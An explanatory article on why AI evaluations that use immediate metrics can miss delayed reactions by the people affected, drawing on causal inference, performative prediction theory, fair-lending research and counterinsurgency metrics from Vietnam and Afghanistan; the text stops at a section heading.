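# Evaluating AI systems when the people they affect react later

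## What it means to judge a system before people have reacted

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring how well it performs and how its use affects people. Evaluators usually take these measurements within days or weeks of the system's action, and often within seconds. An immediate metric is a measure of success read this early, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly or the number of targets a weapon hits. The people a system affects may later change what they do because of it. Such a change is a delayed reaction if it appears only after someone has read the immediate metric. It can undo an early success, add to it, or make no difference.

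A drone strike in Yemen in April 2013 shows how much the two measurements can differ. The World (2013) reported that the strike, on the mountain village of Wessab, killed five people, including its target, whom reports linked to al-Qaeda. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Yemeni tells US Senate ‘drones are fuelling anti-Americanism’* (2013) reported that unnamed intelligence officials called the target an influential trainer and the founder of a local cell. Judged by targets hit, the strike had succeeded by the end of the night. Six days later, Farea Al-Muslimi, a journalist from the village, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the farmers there were frightened and angry, in part because the target met openly with local officials, who could have arrested him (*Statement of Farea Al-Muslimi*, 2013). This is one man's account from the first week, so it can't show whether any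 of the farmers joined al-Qaeda, stopped talking to the authorities or simply went on farming over the next year. Much of the strike's value depends on those later reactions, which a count of the dead doesn't measure.

Counterinsurgency is a government's effort, often with foreign help, to defeat an armed rebellion whose members live among the population. The US Army and Marine Corps manual on the subject, *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2006), calls an operation that kills five insurgents counterproductive if the collateral damage brings in fifty recruits. A later revision, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a general rule that the use of force should not create more enemies. Neither statement estimates how often force has that result, and researchers still dispute whether targeted killings raise or lower later violence.

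### Delay, reaction and scale

The Wessab case combines three features that people often confuse, though each can occur without the others. Any effect on the neighbours' conduct would come late. It would depend on people with their own goals, who decide what to do about the strike. And it would appear in the behaviour of a population, since no single villager's choice determines whether the strike helped.

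A harm can be delayed without being caused by people's reactions. For example, a program that sets drug doses might give one patient slightly too much, causing kidney failure three years later. This harm doesn't depend on anyone changing their plans, and a doctor could find the damage by examining that one patient.

A reaction can be immediate. Suppose an employment office gives a caseworker software that recommends a support programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworker reads a recommendation and ignores it, all within one meeting. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, which therefore had little chance to help anyone, however good they were.

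Some effects of an AI system appear only over a very large number of uses, even though they are immediate and don't depend on how people react. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 questions has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. At ten million answers a day, the model makes about a hundred of these errors on the first day.

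A system's effects can build up over time without any reaction from the people it affects, and such cases are easy to misread. Großmann describes a result by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing, the use of software to decide where to send patrols. More police in a district record more crime there, the software learns from those records, and it sends still more police. The distortion grows over time and across a whole city, even if no resident behaves any differently.

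Slow harms, rare harms and people's reactions require different methods. An evaluator can wait for a slow harm to appear and run more tests to catch a rare one. Reactions are harder to evaluate because data collected before a system existed cannot include people's responses to it. The evaluator has to test the system with people who are free to respond to it, or watch what they do after its release.

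### How developers usually evaluate AI systems

The evaluation horizon is the time between a system's action and the last measurement evaluators use to judge it. It has no natural length. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. If the invention later contributed to severe harm, judging the system by its eventual consequences would mean condemning it for an action that looked reasonable at the time. Somebody therefore has to choose a horizon, preferably in advance. In most AI evaluations, the choice is implicit and the horizon is short.

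In a benchmark test, a developer sends a model a fixed set of questions and scores the replies. Most benchmarks use fixed templates and a single exchange, according to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), so the scoring ends before anybody could act on an answer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) criticises this format for hiding behaviour that builds up over longer use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that major laboratories still often publish such scores when they release a model and present them as signs of progress on safety.

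Benchmark scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to how people react. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses. The problem was in the responses themselves, so a doctor could have spotted it by reading them when they were given.

Testing a system after release does not always mean a longer horizon. A bias test that an outsider runs a year after release still has a horizon of seconds. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. It found that the developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, while the outsiders' work was broader and more rigorous. But the survey covers matters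 that evaluators can often assess without watching anyone use the model, such as bias in its outputs or the leakage of personal data. It excludes effects on people and society, such as those on trust and inequality, because they depend on how somebody deploys the model.

Researchers who design new interfaces do test them with people, but often for only a single session. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this observation about many papers at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, though it is a workshop proposal and gives no count. It lists what one session can miss: early enthusiasm that fades, uses the designer never intended, and people who stop using the tool.

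Ratings of single answers cover an equally short period but have more influence, because developers train models on them. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, object that users often give these ratings before they have checked a claim or followed any advice. Their browser extension asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations immediately, and to reconsider after it detected a related event such as a booking confirmation. In two weeks it captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. Ratings of trust changed (p = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance), and most revisions were downward. The follow-up asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may itself have prompted revisions. The study shows that later judgements can differ from early ones, but eight participants are too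 few to estimate reliably how often they do.

Once a system is running, its operators track measures such as response times, breakdowns and cases per hour. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) describes standard monitoring of this kind as concentrating on technical stability, speed and changes in the incoming data. Such monitoring may continue for years, but each reading covers only what the system has just done. Ten years of response times would not show whether users had come to depend on the system.

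Longer evaluations exist, and Schwartz and colleagues are among those proposing frameworks for running them in real settings. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial of a data-driven advising programme for students, which raised the graduation rate at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. An evaluator who stopped after the first term would have had few or no graduations to count.

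### Finding out what the system caused

An evaluator cannot learn what a system caused just by waiting longer, because other things change in the meantime. Suppose a country has twenty similar towns, and clerks in each town miss 100 false benefit claims a month (the numbers are invented). The government gives ten of the towns, chosen at random, an AI system that flags suspicious claims, and independent auditors count the false claims that are still missed.

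| False claims per town that get through | Towns with the system | Towns without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month before the start | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| First month | 60 | 90 | 30 fewer |
| Twelfth month | 95 | 85 | 10 more |

In the first month, false claims fall by 40 per town where the system operates. They also fall by 10 per town elsewhere, because a new national identity check began at the same time. The towns without the system are the comparison group, used to estimate what would have happened anyway. The treatment effect is the difference the system itself makes, here 30 fewer false claims per town. Crediting the system with all 40 would be confounding, which means mixing up the effect of one cause with that of another.

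In 2017, New Jersey began using algorithmic risk scores to help decide whether to hold defendants before trial. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has fallen by 67 per cent since then, but they caution that such successes are hard to separate from wider reforms by prosecutors. Even a long series of figures from one state is not enough to work out how much the scores and the reforms each contributed.

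By the twelfth month in the invented towns, claimants have learned which wording the system flags, and clerks who trust it have stopped checking claims by hand. The treatment effect is now 10 more false claims per town. This is a sign reversal, meaning that the early and later effects have opposite signs. A mayor who compared the town only with its own past would still see false claims fall from 100 to 95.

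Spillover is an effect on people or places that the system did not act on directly. Suppose that in the first month some claimants avoided the system by filing in towns without it, and that they account for 10 of the 90 false claims there. Without the system, every town would then have had 80. The system therefore removed 20 false claims from each town that used it and added 10 to each town that did not, a net reduction of 10 for every pair of towns. Comparing the 60 false claims in a town with the system to the 90 in a town without it suggested a reduction of 30, because the system had also raised the number in the comparison towns.

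Assigning people to groups at random is often expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers then look for a natural experiment, in which chance or an arbitrary rule has decided who is affected, so that they can compare groups almost as they would in a trial.

### Why counterinsurgency is a useful source

Counterinsurgency campaigns have left decades of data on how people react to military action. Armies logged attacks and casualties by date and place, sometimes for years, and researchers have obtained many of the records. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) used newly declassified records from Iraq to count the tips residents gave Coalition forces. Residents gave fewer tips after government forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did.

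Records like these can also show when a reaction arrives. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, matched 4,077 civilian casualties in Afghanistan with 24,937 reports of violence, district by district, from January 2009 to March 2010. They reasoned that if residents stop informing on insurgents, attacks should rise almost at once, while revenge should take longer because armed groups need time to absorb new fighters. The Afghan data fitted the revenge explanation. A typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to one additional violent incident in an average-sized district over the next six weeks, and to increased violence over six months, with no sign of a short-run effect. An evaluation that ended after two weeks would have missed this increase. The causal claim depends on the assumption that the number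 of civilians harmed in a given two-week period is largely random, after accounting for how heavy the fighting was.

The same researchers found no comparable long-run reaction in Iraq. They suggest that insurgents in Afghanistan were short of fighters, so new recruits made a difference, while insurgents in Iraq, who faced much larger forces, had more to fear from informers. Because the two wars differed, whether early measures mislead has to be tested in each case. Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, observed that debates about drone strikes often depend on untested claims about how non-combatants will respond. A prediction that people's reactions will undo an AI system's early success is also untested until somebody has measured what people did.

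An important weakness of the comparison with AI is that insurgents want the other side to fail, whereas most people who use an AI system want it to work. They can often stop using it, and they are less likely to fight it than to rely on it too much or check its answers more carefully. Violence is also far graver than a bad answer, so we can't use the size of the reaction in Afghanistan to predict how strongly people will react to a chatbot. Ordinary users are more like the civilians, many of whom have taken no side. People on whom an institution uses AI without asking them, such as defendants whom a court scores for risk, are closer to the military case. As Liu and colleagues note, they can only respond to the system's use, appeal or contest it.

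## Mathematical models of delayed reaction

The Afghan data suggested that armed groups take time to absorb recruits, and a stock model shows how much such a delay can hide. Models of this kind follow a quantity over time by adding what flows in and subtracting what flows out. For an armed group with S fighters, the model is:

S(t) = S(t−1) − k(t) + r·k(t−L)

S(t) is the number of fighters at the end of month t. During that month, an army kills or captures k(t) fighters. Each removal brings in r new recruits, who take L months to join, so the recruits who join in month t are responding to removals L months earlier. The model leaves out everything else, including people who would have joined or left anyway.

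Suppose the group starts with 1,000 fighters, the army removes 50 a month from month 1, and recruits take six months to join (the numbers are invented). Nobody joins before month 7, so the group has 700 fighters at the end of month 6, whatever the value of r.

| Month | Fighters if r = 0.7 | Fighters if r = 1 | Fighters if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
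| 7 | 685 | 700 | 715 |
| 12 | 610 | 700 | 790 |
| 26 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 36 | 250 | 700 | 1,150 |

With r = 1.3, 65 recruits replace every 50 fighters lost, so the group grows by 15 a month and is back at 1,000 in month 26. With r = 0.7, 35 recruits replace every 50 lost, and the group shrinks by 15 a month. If the army had done nothing, the group would have stayed at 1,000 in the model, so with r = 1.3 there is a sign reversal after month 26. The dividing line at r = 1 is close to what American commanders in Vietnam called the "crossover point", where an enemy loses fighters faster than it can replace them.

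No analysis of data from the first six months can tell these cases apart, because r multiplies zero during that time and every value of r predicts the same figures. The stocks for r = 0.7 and r = 1.3 differ by 30 fighters in month 7, and the gap grows by 30 a month. If intelligence estimates of the group's size can be wrong by 100 in either direction, the ranges of estimates for the two cases overlap through month 12.

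When r is above 1, the group returns to its starting size in month rL/(r−1). That is month 12 for r = 2, month 26 for r = 1.3 and month 66 for r = 1.1. A mild backlash is harder to notice than a strong one because the campaign looks successful for longer, five and a half years when r = 1.1. The formula doesn't include the number of fighters removed each month, so doubling that number doubles the early reduction in the group's size but doesn't change when the group returns to its starting size.

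Comparing a campaign that continues with one that stops can also mislead. If r = 1.3 and the army stops after month 6, recruits keep arriving for another six months and the group reaches 1,090 fighters in month 12. If the army continues, the group has only 790 fighters by then, but the 300 extra removals will later bring in 390 recruits.

### The "terror stock" model

In *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) fitted a model of this family to three years of data. Suicide bombings in Israel rose until March 2002 and then fell steeply through the end of 2003. The researchers treated the rate of bombings as a function of the "terror stock", the number of terrorists available to plan and carry them out. In the fitted model, killing terror suspects led to enough new recruitment to raise the rate of bombings, while preventive arrests seemed to account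 for most of the decline. Estimated recruitment was correlated with the deaths of suspects but not with those of Palestinian civilians, which surprised the researchers. A count of the suspects removed would have scored an arrest and a killing as equal successes because it leaves out later recruitment.

Kaplan and colleagues inferred recruitment from the bombings that followed, so anything else that raised bombings after a killing could look like recruitment. The decline is also hard to attribute, because the arrests are difficult to separate from the large military takeover of Palestinian towns and cities that Israel began in March 2002. *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* used monthly data for 2001 to 2003 and shot-noise models, in which each event has an effect that fades over time. It again linked arrests with fewer bombings and killings with more. Because it covers the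 same conflict in the same years, it mainly tests whether the result depends on the choice of model. Other researchers disagree. Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, found no significant effect in either direction, and Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, found that killing Palestinian leaders reduced the violence that actually occurred.

### Predictions that change what they predict

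Performative prediction is the theory of predictive models whose use changes the population they predict. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologise" carries out an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory with the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants its model classifies as risky. The high rate makes repayment harder, so more of them default.

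The theory needs three symbols. θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results when an institution uses the model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a single case z. The performative risk, PR(θ), is the average loss on the population that the model itself brings about:

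PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over the cases z in D(θ)

An ordinary test set is drawn from the population before the model's release, so the model's score on it can differ from its performative risk.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these can be different models, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. When everyone pays the same interest rate, 70 per cent of the risky borrowers and 30 per cent of the safe ones default. The bank then adjusts each borrower's interest rate to the predicted risk of default. The actual default rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point the prediction is above 50 per cent, and falls by 0.2 points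 for every point it is below.

| Model | Predicted default rate, risky borrowers | Actual default rate, risky borrowers | Average squared error, all borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The bank's model, trained on old data, predicts the right default rate in testing but is four points too low after release. If the bank retrains it, the prediction rises to 74 per cent, then to 74.8, and settles at 75. The optimal model exaggerates the risk but still has the smallest error, because it pushes risky borrowers towards default and safe ones away from it, which makes both groups easier to predict. This seriously limits the theory's use for evaluating a system's effect on people, because performative risk usually measures how well the institution predicts. In this example, the model with the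 best score causes the most defaults among risky borrowers.

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is always the opposite of the prediction, so that the retrained model switches between 0 and 1 forever. A navigation app could behave in a similar way: it predicts that a side road will be clear, drivers crowd onto it, the retrained app predicts a jam, and the road empties again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

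ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε (epsilon) limits how far the population moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. The theory measures this movement by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if both were heaps of earth. The constant γ (gamma) describes how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. With a larger γ, the best model shifts less when the data change. The constant β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size. If it is 1 or more, retraining never converges in some cases.

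When people react only weakly and the loss function meets further conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, in general, stable models can be far from optimal, even when judged by the institution's own loss. If a model no longer needs retraining, an evaluator can conclude that its predictions fit the population it has produced, but a different model might have produced a better population.

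### Populations that react gradually

In the original theory, a population responds to the current model at once and keeps no memory of earlier ones. If a bank uses the same model in January and in June, it gets the same applicants both times. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, dropped this assumption. In their version the population in round t depends on the model and on the population in the previous round:

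d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t))

Here d(t) is the distribution of people and outcomes, and the transition map Tr determines how it changes. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) adopts this "stateful" version as the general case.

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a fixed share δ (delta) of the population responds to the current model in each round, while the rest doesn't change. If δ is 0.1 and the bank keeps the same model, 10 per cent of the eventual reaction has occurred after one round, 47 per cent after six and 90 per cent after 22. An evaluator who assumed the reaction was complete after one round would underestimate the full reaction by a factor of ten. In another example, some groups learn about a new model later than others and are still responding to an old one. The first measurements then reflect the response of the best-informed people, who may differ from everyone else in what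 they are able to do about the model.

Memory can also destabilise retraining that would otherwise settle. In an example with ε = 0.6 and γ/β = 1, the original condition is easily met. But the population responds both to the new model and to its own previous state, which the last model had shaped, so each retraining step is 1.2 times as large as the one before and the process never settles. Retraining settles in this example only if ε is below 0.5. Brown and colleagues also analysed a slower procedure, in which the institution keeps one model in place until the population has nearly settled before retraining. This helps evaluation because a reaction that builds up while the model stays fixed cannot be a response to a newer version.

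A gradual reaction can even make a system look better. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) studied services whose users leave when they get poor predictions. They proved that if the model stays fixed and better-served groups grow at the expense of others, overall accuracy never ends up lower than it began. Suppose a service is right 90 per cent of the time for one half of its users and 70 per cent for the other half, an average of 80. If the badly served group shrinks to a tenth of the users, the average rises to 88 per cent, although nobody gets better predictions. The operator would see accuracy among current users rise, but would have to count who had left to learn why.

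Waiting for a population to settle may take too long. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, devised a method that estimates the long-run response from recent rounds. It compares changes in the population with changes in the model to estimate how much of each movement is a new response and how much carries over from the previous round. Suppose that changing the model by one unit moves the population by a = 0.1 in the next round, and that a share b = 0.9 of any movement carries over. The total long-run movement is a/(1−b) = 1, ten times the first round's movement. In their experiments, the method did substantially better than earlier ones that were not designed for gradual reactions. The method uses the estimated long-run response to guide training, but an evaluator could use it as a forecast.

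When people react slowly, a small error in the carry-over b can change such a forecast greatly. If the true b is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the long-run movement doubles to 2. The method also assumes that the population's distribution belongs to a known family and would eventually settle in the same place whatever its starting point. It can only extrapolate a reaction that has begun. In the stock model, no recruits arrive in the first six months, so r cannot yet be estimated. Online platforms face a similar problem when they use surrogate indices, which combine several early measurements to predict a later one.

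Two papers from 2026 relax the theory's assumptions about where change comes from. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) allows the population to drift for outside reasons as well, such as the seasons or a change in policy. If outside influences always make up at least a share α (alpha) of the data, the condition for the retraining guarantee becomes ε < γ/((1−α)β). With α = 0.5, people can react twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. The target may still move, however, and retraining on the latest data works badly if outside conditions change quickly. For an evaluator, outside drift is a confounder.

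*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removed all restrictions on how people react. Earlier results had required small changes in a model to have small effects, which excludes many ordinary decisions. For example, a school that offers extra help to every student below a cutoff treats two students with nearly identical scores very differently. Farina and Perdomo proved that "no-regret" algorithms reach a form of stability even if the population reacts to the entire history of earlier models. These algorithms keep updating a model so that its average loss eventually comes close to, or beats, that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. In the version where people react only to the current model, the institution has to choose at random among the models it has trained, since a single stable model may not exist.

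This kind of stability depends on how models compare on the data that actually occurred, not on the data each would have produced. In the loan example, the stable model predicts a default rate of 75 per cent and gets exactly that, so no other model would have predicted those borrowers' defaults better. But the bank's own interest rates caused five of those 75 percentage points. Farina and Perdomo also note that, in the worst cases, a stable solution has the highest performative risk of all.

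### Fair lending rules and their later effects

Lending rules are one of the few topics in this literature where researchers measure what later happens to the people affected. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) examined how a bank's lending decisions change the average credit scores of two groups, one of them disadvantaged. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. They compared a bank that only maximises profit with banks that follow one of two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay.

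An invented example shows how demographic parity can backfire. Repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 100, so the score rises on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 80 per cent. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 per cent chance and 60 have a 40 per cent chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

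| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|
| 20% (maximum profit) | +7 |
| 40% | +8 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −4 |

Liu, Dean and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the outcome curve. If the bank lends to 40 per cent of the other group, demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group slightly more than profit-seeking does, but if it lends to 70 per cent, the same rule lowers that group's average score. Lending rates are equal from the first day in both cases, so an immediate fairness metric shows complete success.

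They found that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the circumstances. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average score. In some cases demographic parity causes a decline and equal opportunity does not. Experiments with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with these predictions, although the researchers had to assume how much a loan would change a score. They also found that fairness rules are less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, because the bank was lending too little to that group and extra loans have more room to help.

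The model covers a single round of lending, and its borrowers don't change their plans in response to the rule, so the decline is a slow harm rather than a delayed reaction. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes training models under explicit limits on harms of this kind. This requires a measure of how an earlier model's decision later affected each person in the training data, which an institution has only if it followed up with those people.

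*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) adds a reaction in which people apply more often when others in their group have recently received loans, and less often when the group keeps getting refused. Members of wealthier groups also apply more. The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with characteristics based on a real income dataset in which men are wealthier. An automated lender learns a policy over 1,000 episodes of 200 decisions each, then operates for 3,000 more. The researchers averaged the results of ten runs.

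A lender with a penalty for breaking equal opportunity met the rule early, when the difference in approval rates between men and women fell to 0.01. From then on the penalty had no effect and the lender pursued only profit. Men, who had started out wealthier, came to file four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan in an episode peaked at roughly 5 to 7 per cent, then fell to 1.8 per cent as women gradually stopped applying. Approval rates could not reflect this fall because they exclude people who no longer apply. The final wealth gap was 1,087 units, only slightly smaller than the 1,181 units under a lender that ignored fairness.

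When the researchers penalised the wealth gap itself, a lender that had learned to anticipate applicants' reactions ended with an average gap of 47 units, though the standard deviation across the ten runs was 82. It kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. A lender with the same penalty that ignored applicants' reactions ended with an average gap of 745 units, and its results varied enormously between runs.

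### What an evaluator would still need to find out

All of these results depend on a reaction that the researchers specified in advance. The credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues starts from real financial data, but its applicants adjust their finances according to a formula. Palit and colleagues chose the rule by which an approval encourages later applications in the lending simulator. They describe the simulator as a test-bed for comparing methods, not as a universal recipe. These results show the consequences of an assumed reaction but cannot establish whether people react that way.

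Different assumptions can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. In Liu, Dean and colleagues' model, a profit-seeking bank does not lower the disadvantaged group's average score. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, a profit-seeking lender leaves a large gap between men and women. The results differ partly because the first is a change in one group's score and the second is a gap between groups, and a group can gain while falling further behind. They also differ partly because default lowers a borrower's credit score in the earlier model but has no consequences for the borrower in the simulator, where generous lending therefore carries no risk for the people who receive it. A regulator choosing between the two models would need to know how default affects real borrowers.

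Kehrenberg and colleagues sort methods in this field by how much an institution must know about D(θ) to use them. An institution that knows D(θ) in detail can simulate the population's response as often as it likes and train a nearly optimal model without trying anything on real people. An institution that knows less has to release models and observe what happens. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee holds without any knowledge of the reaction, but it covers only how well the models predict.

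Even with perfect knowledge of D(θ), evaluators could only compare one model with another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework has no case in which the institution uses no model, so it can't define the effect of introducing a model. Estimating that effect requires a comparison group without the system, as in the benefit-fraud example.

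## How counterinsurgency campaigns measured their own progress

Commanders fighting insurgents usually have no front line to follow, as they would in a war between armies, so they look for other signs that they are winning, such as the number of insurgents killed. Military staffs call this work operations assessment. Large staffs did it for years in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but many of their assessments turned out to be wrong, and delayed reactions explain only some of those errors.

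### Counting bodies in Vietnam

The body count was the number of enemy dead that units reported. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of operations assessment, describes it as the main American measure of progress from 1966 to 1968. It was meant to identify the crossover point, where the enemy's losses would outpace its recruitment. Commanders also tracked the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American death. Ben Connable, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, traces the practice of measuring progress by enemy dead to the Korean War in a chapter of Williams, Bexfield and colleagues' *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO volume. American generals began citing enemy dead after that war reached a stalemate in 1951, because they could no longer show progress by ground gained.

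Finding the crossover point requires accurate counts of at least the enemy's losses and its replacements. In an invented example, units report 6,000 enemy dead in a month when 5,000 recruits join, so the enemy seems to have shrunk by 1,000. If 1,500 of the reported dead were civilians or never existed, the enemy actually grew by 500.

Accurate figures can mislead too. In the stock model with r = 1.3, the army is past the crossover point until the first recruits arrive, then falls back behind it.

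Each measure changed how units behaved. Commanders were judged successful if their body counts were high, so killing often became the only objective of battalions and even divisions. Philip Caputo, a Marine platoon commander whose memoir Connable quotes, recalled the rule of thumb "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC", meaning Viet Cong, the insurgents. The kill ratio put commanders under pressure to show that their units had killed many enemy fighters for each American who died, and claiming extra enemy dead was an easy way to improve it. Units also misreported their figures because their superiors demanded progress towards the crossover point. To check a claim, commanders had to send soldiers to look for bodies. Some soldiers died on these missions, commanders became reluctant to order more of them, and many officers gave up on accuracy.

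The soldiers who supplied the figures inflated them in reaction to being measured. An independent count in the same week might have corrected the figures, but waiting another year would not have. However, when a civilian was killed and listed as an enemy fighter, the body count recorded his death as progress, even though his relatives might later help the insurgents because of it.

Adding more numbers did not solve the problem. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, reported for September 1967 that the Viet Cong in one region had lost 75 more weapons than in August, and that aircraft had moved 33,970 South Vietnamese troops. Connable objects that losses like these mean little without the enemy's total strength or some evidence that the losses were bringing the enemy closer to defeat. Paul McCloskey, a congressman who visited Westmoreland's headquarters, could not recall hearing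 of a single unfavourable trend. He also saw a manual with instructions for staff to give visiting members of Congress only favourable facts.

Kapstein's *Military Metrics* describes a congressional group that saw lopsided casualty figures and doubted that North Vietnam could bear such losses much longer. Saigon fell within nine months of the group's report. The error was more in the choice of variable than in its timing, since casualty figures don't measure how many deaths a government will accept.

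### Progress in Afghanistan that did not last

By 2011 the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, was collecting far more than body counts. One regional command required its units to report over 400 metrics, according to Connable, and a senior assessment officer put the total across the country at more than 2,000. ISAF staff also rated each district and coloured maps accordingly. For a district to be rated "active support for the government", more than 70 per cent of residents had to accept the authority of the government or of traditional leaders who did not oppose it, open support for the government had to be routine, and a large majority of residents had to be satisfied with their living conditions.

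In another chapter of Williams and colleagues, Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA who later helped ISAF redesign its assessments, explains how such ratings went wrong. An officer who placed some criteria at level two and others at level four might average them and report level three, even though none of the criteria were at that level.

Schroden also describes a "saw tooth" pattern. A new unit arrived, rated its district worse than its predecessor had, and then recorded steady improvement until it left. Suppose each unit rates the district at level two when it arrives and level four when it leaves. After five tours, commanders have reported ten levels of improvement, and the next unit will start at two again. On a graph, the drop at each handover looks like a delayed reaction to the previous unit's work. An evaluator could check whether it is by having both units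 rate the district in the same week.

The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) found that agencies had often measured whether contractors did the work rather than whether it helped. SIGAR warned, in a passage quoted in Reason's *The Afghanistan Lessons America Refused To Learn*, that a project that completed its tasks would count as "successful" whether or not it contributed to broader goals. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) covers twenty years of reconstruction, which cost over $145 billion. Its lessons, as Task & Purpose lists them, include unrealistic timelines, projects that could not be sustained and too little monitoring. A clinic that nobody can afford to run passes inspection on the day it opens and closes later. This failure is delayed but doesn't depend on patients changing their behaviour, and a second inspection two years later would catch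 it.

Other projects also failed because of how people reacted, but the reaction was immediate. Small Wars Journal's *Afghanistan, A History Already Forgotten* (2025) describes new schools that often stood empty because pupils were not safe from Taliban reprisals. A count of schools built would include them, but a visitor in the first week of term could have seen that they were empty.

The same article describes a programme that worked at first. From 2010, American special forces chose villages carefully and helped them set up local police. Under pressure for faster results, the programme grew too quickly for proper vetting. Many recruits brutalised residents or were secretly Taliban, and others existed only on paper so that their commanders could pocket the salaries. The early result may have been correct for carefully vetted police, but it was weak evidence about the hurried version that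 followed. An evaluator would have needed to test the expanded programme as a new one.

Violence also fell in Iraq when the United States sent extra troops in the "surge" of 2007 and 2008. Jost (2026), in *Between Tactical Success and Strategic Failure*, writes that the gains did not last after the American withdrawal because local institutions lacked the capacity or legitimacy to maintain them. Violence can return simply because the troops suppressing it have left, so its return doesn't show that the surge provoked anyone.

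Long War Journal's *Real progress in Afghanistan … but to what end?* (2011) reported definite signs of momentum over the previous six months, including in Sangin, until then the deadliest area for foreign troops. Ten years later the Taliban took over the country, and CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"* described the American effort as largely obliterated within a few months. Because so much changed in that decade, including the departure of the foreign troops, the collapse doesn't show whether the progress in Sangin was false or was real and later lost.

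David Kilcullen, a former Australian infantry officer who advised American commanders in both wars, gives the clearest description of a delayed reaction in his book *Counterinsurgency*. He reports that units reviewing their own work in Afghanistan often found they had tried to fix too many grievances at once. This had raised residents' hopes and then disappointed them, so people stopped believing the units' promises. A count of projects started would have risen throughout. Kilcullen based this on the experience of field teams and does not say how many districts it happened in.

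### Connable's case against central totals

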